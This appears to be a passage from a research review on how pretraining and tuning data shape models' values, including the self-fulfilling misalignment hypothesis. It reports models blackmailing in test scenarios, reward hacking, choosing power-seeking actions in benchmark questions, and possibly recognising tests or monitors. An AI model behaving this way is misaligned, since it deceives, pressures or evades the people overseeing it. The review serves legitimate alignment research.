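Another approach starts from a model's answer and searches the training data for matching text. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, tracing 26,382 of its English answers to moral questions. About 3% of the words matched training documents verbatim, and more than 90% of the matching documents came from DCLM's web pages. Of the matching documents, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training.

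These percentages are weak evidence of which stage shaped the answers. Pretraining data makes up nearly all the text a model is trained on, so most matches to any fluent paragraph would come from it. Tuning data is such a small part of the total that even 2.8% of the matches is probably far more than its share of the text.

Farid and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a sign that the model abstracts from many sources instead of reproducing them. Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training data about equally, which counts against simple memorisation. But a model that took its moral verdicts from a few websites and reworded them would also show little verbatim overlap. The researchers warn that a match doesn't establish that a document caused a judgement. Removing the matching documents and retraining the model, known as a data ablation, could test whether they did.

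The study also found that, across 13 models, moral judgements agreed much better with those of English speakers (F1 of 0.75) than with those of Hindi speakers (0.32), even though each group had judged dilemmas in its own language. Yet one tuned model, Qwen 3.5 27B, explained its judgements similarly across languages, appealing mostly to consequences in five of the six, though mostly to duty in Hindi. Appeals to divine command made up at most 3% in any language, which fits Wingate and colleagues' finding that religion is scarce in everyday advice.

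### Models that have read only old text

Nearly all current models learn from the modern web, directly or through other models' output. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ask how much of what researchers believe about language models is about this one source. They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. One aim of the History LLMs project in Zurich is to reconstruct what people in the past believed, according to Broadstreet's *History LLMs*. The project's Ranke-4B models have cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946, according to Luo, Shinnick and colleagues' *A Language Model from 1913* (2026).

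*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the moral judgements of talkie and GPT-5.5. Both models completed 12 sentences on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty and married women's paid work, with 25 samples for each. Their completions expressed opposite views on ten of the sentences. In talkie's completions, for example, spanking a misbehaving child was justifiable and marriage between people of different races was unsuccessful.

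The researchers point out that the figure of ten out of 12 can't be generalized to all moral questions, because they chose contested subjects and, for some of them, deliberately looked for questions on which American opinion had changed substantially. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so they forced it to choose. Talkie's verdicts also agreed with the oldest available Gallup polls on only five of eight questions, though those polls date from 1936 or later.

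The cause of the differences is also uncertain because GPT-5.5 has had extensive post-training. The paper describes talkie as instruction-tuned in some places and not instruction-tuned in another. If the team used the tuned version, some modern influence is likely. Its developers tuned it partly on etiquette manuals and old encyclopedias, but they also used a language model to judge its answers, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. The date boundary is also imperfect, since Luo and colleagues note that talkie can name the US president in 1936.

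Talkie's developers also released a modern base model with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation. Asking both base models to complete the 12 sentences would be a much better comparison, because it would rule out post-training and size as explanations for any differences, leaving mainly the training text.

A model trained on old text can also reproduce the hatreds of its period in some outputs and not in others. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. One model continued the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with a passage about a Jewish tavern-keeper spreading drunkenness, and a larger one produced made-up population figures about foreign Jews. When the larger model was given a neutral opening for a news item from Warsaw, it wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, but they fit the earlier description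 of a model as a mixture of writers, where the prompt determines how much weight the antisemitic columnists get.

Old print also comes from a narrow sample of the people alive at the time. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* finds that the characters talkie produces are mostly the kind of well-off, literate people who published in the 19th century, such as physicians, journalists and gentlemen. What talkie writes about married women taking paid work therefore reflects the views of such men more than those of the women who did the work.

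## Technical forums and writing about AI

Corpus builders often add forum text on purpose because it contains many questions with answers. In The Pile, the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange supply about 5% of the text, and the technology forum Hacker News supplies about 0.6%. Another 10% consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which are mostly not forum posts. Reddit posts and comments make up roughly 3% of the first Dolma corpus. Dolma 3, like FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, has no separate forum section, so its only forum text is in the pages kept from its web crawl.

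Most of what researchers know about the effects of technical forum text concerns skills. The filter behind DCLM-Baseline, which was trained partly on forum answers, raised models' exam scores. But no published experiment appears to have compared the moral or political answers of models that differ only in whether their pretraining data included Stack Exchange or Hacker News. Longpre and colleagues left out some of The Pile's sources, but they measured toxicity and question answering. Feng and colleagues did measure political scores, but they used Reddit posts chosen for their political leaning. It is only speculation that a thread about sorting a list in Python may also pass on dispositions, perhaps impatience with badly posed questions.

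Technical forums also discuss AI at length, and researchers have tested the effect of text on that subject much more directly.

### The self-fulfilling hypothesis

When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the related text in a web corpus includes descriptions of helpful chatbots, but also stories about the Terminator, news reports of chatbots going wrong, and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. If much of this text shows AI systems lying and seizing power, a model told that it is an AI may do the same. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay. If he is right, writing about the dangers of AI may make those dangers worse.

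The hypothesis relies on out-of-context learning, as in the Pangolin example. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found this kind of effect for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In preliminary experiments, they trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no demonstrations of it. This training could make models reward hack more or less often.

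In one test scenario, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In a post quoted by Euronews (2026), Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

Others are more doubtful. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as saying the idea is still "pretty hypothetical". AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has a minority influence on a model's alignment, and that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be. The blackmail results make Claude 4 a less reassuring example, though they came from a contrived scenario.

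### Four models with different reading about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test of the hypothesis. Besides the ordinary and positive-text models described earlier, they trained a filtered model and a negative-text one. All four had 6.9 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining:

- an unfiltered model, trained on the ordinary corpus;
- a filtered model, trained after a blocklist had removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data;
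- a model trained on the ordinary corpus plus machine-written documents about AI systems that misbehave;
- a model trained on the ordinary corpus plus machine-written documents about AI systems that behave well.

The added documents came to about 1% of the tokens. In the filtered corpus, repeats of other documents replaced the ones removed.

To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI risk. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. For each question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the good choice and about as many in which it makes the bad one. The documents included news articles, research papers and film plots. A second set of 1,503 questions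 came from a textbook on AI safety, and the team created no documents for it.

The team also trained versions that received the added documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. These versions were trained on about a tenth as much added text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-training columns are for models given the instruction "You are an AI assistant", which is closest to the wording used for the base models.

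| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Negative text added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Negative text in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 47% | 41% |
| Negative text at the end only | 74% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
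| Positive text added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Positive text in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive text at the end only | 1% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

Among the base models, filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions. This is the only comparison that shows the effect of what people have written about AI, since the others add machine-written text. Negative text spread throughout training had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook ones. A much smaller amount concentrated near the end of training had a large effect on both. Positive text had a large effect regardless of when in training the model received it.

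### A surprise after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The positive-text models kept most of their advantage. But the model trained on negative text throughout ended up at 27%, well below the unfiltered model's 41%. With the instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", the figures were 21% and 34%.

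Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found for toxic text. The negative documents may also have taught the model to tell the two kinds of action apart, so that post-training only had to reverse its choice. Neither explanation accounts for the models that received negative text late, which still made misaligned choices more often than the unfiltered model after the same post-training. Oddly, the model trained on negative text throughout had already begun making substantially fewer misaligned choices over roughly the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, although the share of negative documents had not changed. The team trained only one model of each kind, so chance could partly explain the results.

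The positive-text models got slightly or considerably worse during post-training. The team attributes this to the safety examples, which were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language rather than AI systems deceiving people or seeking power.

After post-training, adding the instruction "You are an AI assistant" raised the unfiltered model's misaligned choices from 35% to 41% on the article questions and from 29% to 39% on the textbook questions. It changed the filtered model's rates by about one percentage point. This difference supports the hypothesis, since one would expect it if the unfiltered model had learned unflattering things about AI systems. However, the instruction made no difference to the model trained on negative text throughout, which should have learned even more of them.

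When the team trained the finished models on about 700 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the rates stayed about the same. But training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations made all four main models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Positive text did not consistently protect against this.

### How much the test can show

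The added documents describe the situations in the article questions, so they closely match the test. The textbook questions are a better check, but the same model wrote them in the same format and on similar themes. The right answer is also obvious. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when asked to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when asked to answer as a misaligned AI would. A small model could therefore do well by learning that the AI in such stories picks the option with more openness and human oversight. That disposition may not affect what the model does in a long task where nobody lists the options.

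Chance on this test is 50%, so the unfiltered base model's score of 45% doesn't show an inclination to seize power. Part of that score could come from a tendency to choose whichever option is listed first, which was strongest in the unfiltered model. Answers chosen this way score 50% when averaged over both orders. If they made up a fifth of the model's answers, its score on the rest would be (45 − 10) / 0.8, or about 44%, so the tendency would explain only about one point of the 14-point gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. The unfiltered model also started from a checkpoint made for an earlier project, so the two models may differ in ways other than the filtering.

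The blocklist makes the filtering result harder to interpret. It removed any document containing certain terms, such as "transformer", "OpenAI" or "Skynet", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". The team designed it to catch all 230 hostile examples in a labelled sample while removing less than 10% of the data. It also removed many technical articles about machine learning, and a podcast transcript that partly advertised a networking course, because a guest talked about conflict between humans and another intelligent species. The improvement could therefore come from removing hostile stories, neutral news or computer science. On personality tests, the filtered model scored closer to chance than the others, which the team takes as a sign that it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

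The effect might also be smaller in a model with more training. Tice and colleagues gave the same questions to OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, two finished models of about the same size as their own. These chose the misaligned action on 13% and 14% of the article questions, almost as rarely as the model trained on positive text throughout. The Allen Institute, which developed them, had not added the team's documents, so a longer and more complete training process may have much the same effect. More runs would help settle this and would not be very expensive, since each of the team's models cost about $35,000 to train.

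### Results from larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested some of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. The researchers made three versions of one pretrained model, training one on 230,000 positive documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of negative documents, and the third on neither. All three then had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect.

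The three versions ranked in the expected order on the questions written by Tice and colleagues, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The difference mostly disappeared on other tests. The positive and negative versions scored about the same on five of seven tests in which the model answers a message. The seven covered matters such as deception, blackmail and removing safety checks. The positive version did better on blackmail, and the negative version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In agentic tests, where the model acts over several steps, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. One of these tests used coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating.

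Both versions trained on extra documents did at least as well on every chat test as the version trained without them. This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which stories about bad AI systems make a model worse. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make alignment more salient to the model, which may then learn good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning. The documents might also have made the model better at recognising tests.

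OpenAI's negative result is limited to one collection of documents, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. It also provides little evidence about ordinary web text, because all three versions had already been trained on whatever the original pretraining corpus contained about AI, and the researchers did not train a version without it.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used an invented setting instead of existing ideas about AI. They wrote documents about dispatchers who assign crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples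 with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the later examples did not cover. The model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter. When Baines and colleagues removed demonstrations of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions, the benefit shrank. The rules were fictional and the team did not filter any pretraining data, so this does not replicate the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment. But it suggests that descriptions of good conduct may not be enough when other examples contradict them.

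Anthropic has had more success. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on stories about AI systems that behave admirably and on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution, the company's account of how Claude should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, just 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misaligned actions, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar tests.

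Tice and colleagues tried public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and found them much less effective than documents matched to the test questions. Anthropic's models were probably much more capable, and it built its stories around the principles it wanted to teach. Either difference could explain why Anthropic's stories worked better.

The Anthropic experiments show that positive text can help, but they do not show that hostile portrayals of AI caused the original blackmail. To show that, the company would have had to remove those portrayals from the training data and retrain the model. Its evidence is indirect. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the model was then relying more on what it had learned about AI systems in pretraining.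 That is plausible, but the name change could also have weakened the effect of safety training that used the name Claude.

### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

In the results so far, adding positive text seems to work better than filtering. The base model made misaligned choices on 31% of the article questions with filtering alone, 9% with positive text alone, and 4% with both. After post-training, the rates were 12% with positive text alone and 11% with both. Maini and colleagues found something similar for unsafe web pages.

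However, the comparison somewhat favors adding positive documents, because they were written to match the test, while the filter could only remove what was already on the web. A fairer experiment would compare filtering with adding positive documents on subjects unrelated to the test. The weak results from fiction suggest that adding text would then have a much smaller advantage.

Filtering is also less practical, because a developer who wants a model to help with programming can hardly remove most text about machine learning. Adding positive text lowered the average score on seven tests of ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Some of this loss may be unrelated to the documents' message, since adding negative text throughout lowered the average to 46%.

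Narrower filters could still be useful. Tice and colleagues suggest removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when someone is watching. This would limit what the model knows, so it could help whether or not stories about hostile AI make models hostile.

Filters for text about AI would miss human characters who influence the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, 100 of which featured a helpful adviser who began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In other experiments, assistants picked up more habits from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. These models learned from small sets of stories after pretraining, so similar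 characters scattered through a web corpus could have a much weaker effect. But if pretraining works the same way, a novel about a resentful butler, which a blocklist of AI terms would leave in, could affect an assistant as much as a novel about a resentful robot.

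## How much remains after tuning

Most people only ever use tuned assistants, so a leaning from pretraining matters to them only if it survives post-training. One view is that it does, because tuning mostly selects among behaviours the base model has already learned. Another is that tuning largely replaces the base model's values, so two quite different base models would end up much the same. Earlier results are mixed. Tice and colleagues' models kept most of the benefit of positive text about AI after tuning. But the tuning data that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned left far more heavily than any pretraining corpus, so it could create a lean of its own.

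The mathematics of tuning allows for both. In reinforcement learning, developers usually reward good answers while penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result:

p_tuned(y|x) = p_start(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answering prompt x with y, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If one answer earns Δ more reward than another, tuning multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(βΔ). Suppose the reward favours "mistake" in the rent example, and two base models start from different places:

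| Share of "mistake" before tuning | After mild tuning (βΔ = 1) | After strong tuning (βΔ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 60% | 99% |
| 5% | 13% | 89% |

The two models still usually give opposite answers after mild tuning, but after strong tuning they usually give the same answer, and "necessity" becomes rare in both.

### Whether tuned models spring back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that a base model resists tuning and a tuned model drifts back towards its pretraining behaviour after a little more training.

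Their argument relies on a link between prediction and compression. A program can use a model's predictions to shorten a text, spending −log₂ p bits on a token with probability p, so lowering the training loss is the same as shrinking the file. Ji and colleagues treat a tuned model as one compressed archive of everything it has trained on, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size. Adding new text worsens the archive's fit to the old text, and the total cost is lowest if most of the damage falls on the small tuning set. Roughly,

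|D₁| · Δ₁ = |D₂| · Δ₂

where |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and tuning sets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how much worse the model fits each. With 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 6 billion of tuning text, the fit to the tuning text would worsen a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same pull.

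The proof treats the datasets as a single pool, but real training uses them in sequence, and the midtraining experiments showed that late text can have an outsized effect. If only size mattered, 6 billion tokens of tuning would barely change a model. The formula also doesn't show that the model returns to where it began, since it could move towards the new text instead.

To test for resistance, the team split a tuning dataset into three parts and saved the model after training on each. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The loss may have been lower only because the earlier versions' answers were more predictable. The earlier versions were also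 already partly tuned, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether models return to their pretraining behaviour.

To test for rebound, researchers tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Scores for safety or positive sentiment fell quickly, then levelled off. Models first tuned on more safe answers or positive reviews fell faster and ended lower. The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

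These results fit the theory, but the second round of training taught the models to write unsafe answers or negative reviews, so their scores could have fallen without any return to pretrained behaviour. Larger models may also just learn faster from a few examples. Further training on unrelated material is a better test, but earlier experiments of this kind gave conflicting results. Training on harmless mathematics undid much of the safety tuning in Maini and colleagues' models, while training on multiple-choice questions and Python code hardly affected Tice and colleagues' models. Elasticity is therefore plausible for some behaviours, but it isn't an established law. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples.

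### Giving different base models the same tuning

Another way to compare the effects of pretraining and tuning is to swap the tuning data between base models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this with OLMo 7B and T5 11B in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, running each of the four combinations three times. They scored the results on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. The scores grouped better by base model (0.104) than by tuning data (0.028), on a measure that runs from −1 to 1.

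Even 0.104 means the groups overlap a lot, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text. But the pattern was the same for versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had tuned.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines preferences that are closer to values than cognitive biases are. The team gave ten reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible answers by score. Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", more than those built on Meta's Llama did, and words about individual goals, such as "freedom", less. The base models' own probabilities differed in the same way.

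Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models on identical preference data. The gap narrowed, but offsetting it took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers, and models built on Qwen still differed from both. A leaning from pretraining can therefore influence an assistant twice, through p_start and through r. However, one-word answers are a narrow test, and the study doesn't identify which pretraining text caused the gap.

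*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how models balance honesty and kindness, for example when someone asks about a bad cake they baked. This balance changed most in the first quarter of preference tuning, but the choice of starting model still seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the tuning method. The starting models had already gone through instruction tuning, so the differences between them may not all come from pretraining.

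### When stances move during tuning

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for the second view. The team asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at intervals throughout tuning. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. The team then measured how far the average probability of each stance moved, and what fraction of the training steps passed before that probability came close to its highest or lowest value.

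Stances shifted early in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of its responses on immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of training. When it was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, the neutral share barely changed and the supportive share rose by 15 points. In both cases, the model moved towards the most common stance in its training data, since 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

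Bhatia and colleagues report that preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed little, because the better and worse answers in them differ mostly in style. But in their own figures, one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration.

The researchers also built pairs of answers that took opposite sides. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that penalises distance from the starting model, left stances on immigration almost unchanged. DPO, which learns directly from the pairs, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when they were opposed. This is what the formula would suggest, since an answer that starts with a low probability needs a stronger training signal.

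Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that supervised fine-tuning matters most for safety behaviour. They applied only this stage of tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models closely matched the finished products on tests of unsafe answers, excessive refusals and cheating on coding problems. The team attributes this behaviour to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, and warns against assuming the same of other model families.

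Neither study varied the pretraining text, so neither can show that tuning overrides its effects. The model may well have already been able to express a stance that appears within the first 9% of a tuning run. Some of the change in stance also seems to reflect response style. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking a position, and they link Alpaca's support to the general agreeableness of machine-written examples.

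### One default and fewer alternatives

A model could favour one side by default and still be able to argue the other on request. Dierking and colleagues tested whether tuning preserves that ability, which they call steerability. They used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, each expressing one end of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six scales, they trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one end.

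Supervised fine-tuning soon led the models to choose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. The models also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. Both effects also appeared with reinforcement learning and DPO, and grew as training continued.

To find out why steerability fell, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which answer matched a described perspective. Scores on this test fell along with steerability, so they conclude that the models mostly couldn't recognise the other side's answer, rather than refusing to give it. But a question counted as recognised only if the model matched both perspectives correctly, so a model that habitually picked the trained side's option would fail however well it understood the other side. Some models that no longer chose the opposing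 option could still argue for it in their own words, though further training weakened this ability too.

A small amount of training on the recognition questions raised Llama's recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained default. The ability was easy to restore, so it had probably not been lost. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may have helped the recovery. The experiment is also deliberately extreme, since it trains one value in one direction, while companies train for many aims at once.

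Released models show a milder form of the same loss. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were harder to steer with prompts than their base versions, though a different tuning method usually avoided the problem.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, using 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 7B. The finished reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the finished chat model kept 34%. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%. Most of the reasoning model's loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which used examples from only two other models.

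On a set of prompts about contested values, the reasoning model lost 78% of its diversity. Its answers still tended to contradict one another, so they may express several positions in a narrower style, or they may just be incoherent. The chat model's answers became more alike in substance as well as style.

### Whether cultural content disappears from the data

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) look for a cause of narrowing in the training data. They used the language model Command A to label 5.6 million texts for cultural content, subject, place and other properties. Cultural content included facts about a culture, social norms, preferences, stereotypes, and things like food and holidays.

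| Stage | Dataset | Texts with cultural content | The same, within humanities and arts | Share of texts about mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% | 88% | 0.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12% | 49% | 42% |
| Preference tuning | UltraFeedback | 18% | 36% | 4% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 26% | 89% |

Much of the drop in cultural share comes from Dolci's different mix of subjects. If each subject had the same cultural share in Dolci as in CulturaX, the total would be about 35%. The remaining drop, from 35% to 12%, is harder to interpret because the team labelled whole documents in pretraining but only the user's prompts in later stages, and a long web page is much more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request. The team also chose a mostly non-English pretraining sample.

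The labels are uncertain. Three people labelling English texts for culture had an agreement score of only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This uncertainty is unlikely to explain the fall in the share of cultural text from 65% to below 1%, but it makes the intermediate figures unreliable. The geographic range of the cultural text did not necessarily narrow, since the places mentioned in Dolci's cultural examples were more varied than those in CulturaX.

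The paper's subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data", claims more than its experiments show. The team first trained a finished 3.35-billion-parameter model further on only the culturally labelled examples. Its score on a test of social norms rose by only 0.2 points, and its mathematics score fell by 5. They then tuned the base version on the full dataset with the labels written into the examples. Compared with tuning on the same data without labels, this raised the social norms score by 8 points and the score on a stereotype test by 6, but lowered the score on a cultural knowledge test by 1.

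The labels added no new cultural examples, so the gains suggest the model had trouble using what its data already contained. Sahu and colleagues also cite earlier successes with tuning data that people had written or chosen for its cultural content, which is some evidence that tuning can supply what is missing. They did not vary the cultural text in pretraining, and they acknowledge they don't know how much cultural knowledge tuning erases.

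### Direction, strength and range

The two views conflict less when the direction of a model's leaning is distinguished from its strength and from the range of views the model can express. A base model that splits 64–36 in favour of rent caps leans the same way as an assistant that always calls them necessary. A study that records only the favoured side would find that tuning changed nothing, while one that records the share of each answer would find a large effect.

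The direction in which a model leans on an issue seems to survive tuning that has little to do with that issue. Preference data about helpfulness did not quickly remove the gap between "love" and "freedom", and human feedback left the prejudice against African American Language largely in place. Yu and colleagues found that tuning mostly rearranged moral distinctions that base models already made. But developers can reverse a lean by tuning on the issue itself. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, models ended up favoring the side they were trained toward even when they had started out leaning the other way.

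How strongly a model expresses its values changes much more easily, and supervised examples can change it unintentionally. A model looks neutral after training on cautious answers and committed after training on agreeable ones.

Tuning usually narrows the range of views a model gives, though the quick recovery in Dierking and colleagues' tests suggests that the model may still be able to give views it has stopped giving. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces, so if pretraining never supplied a perspective, developers would have to teach it with new text.
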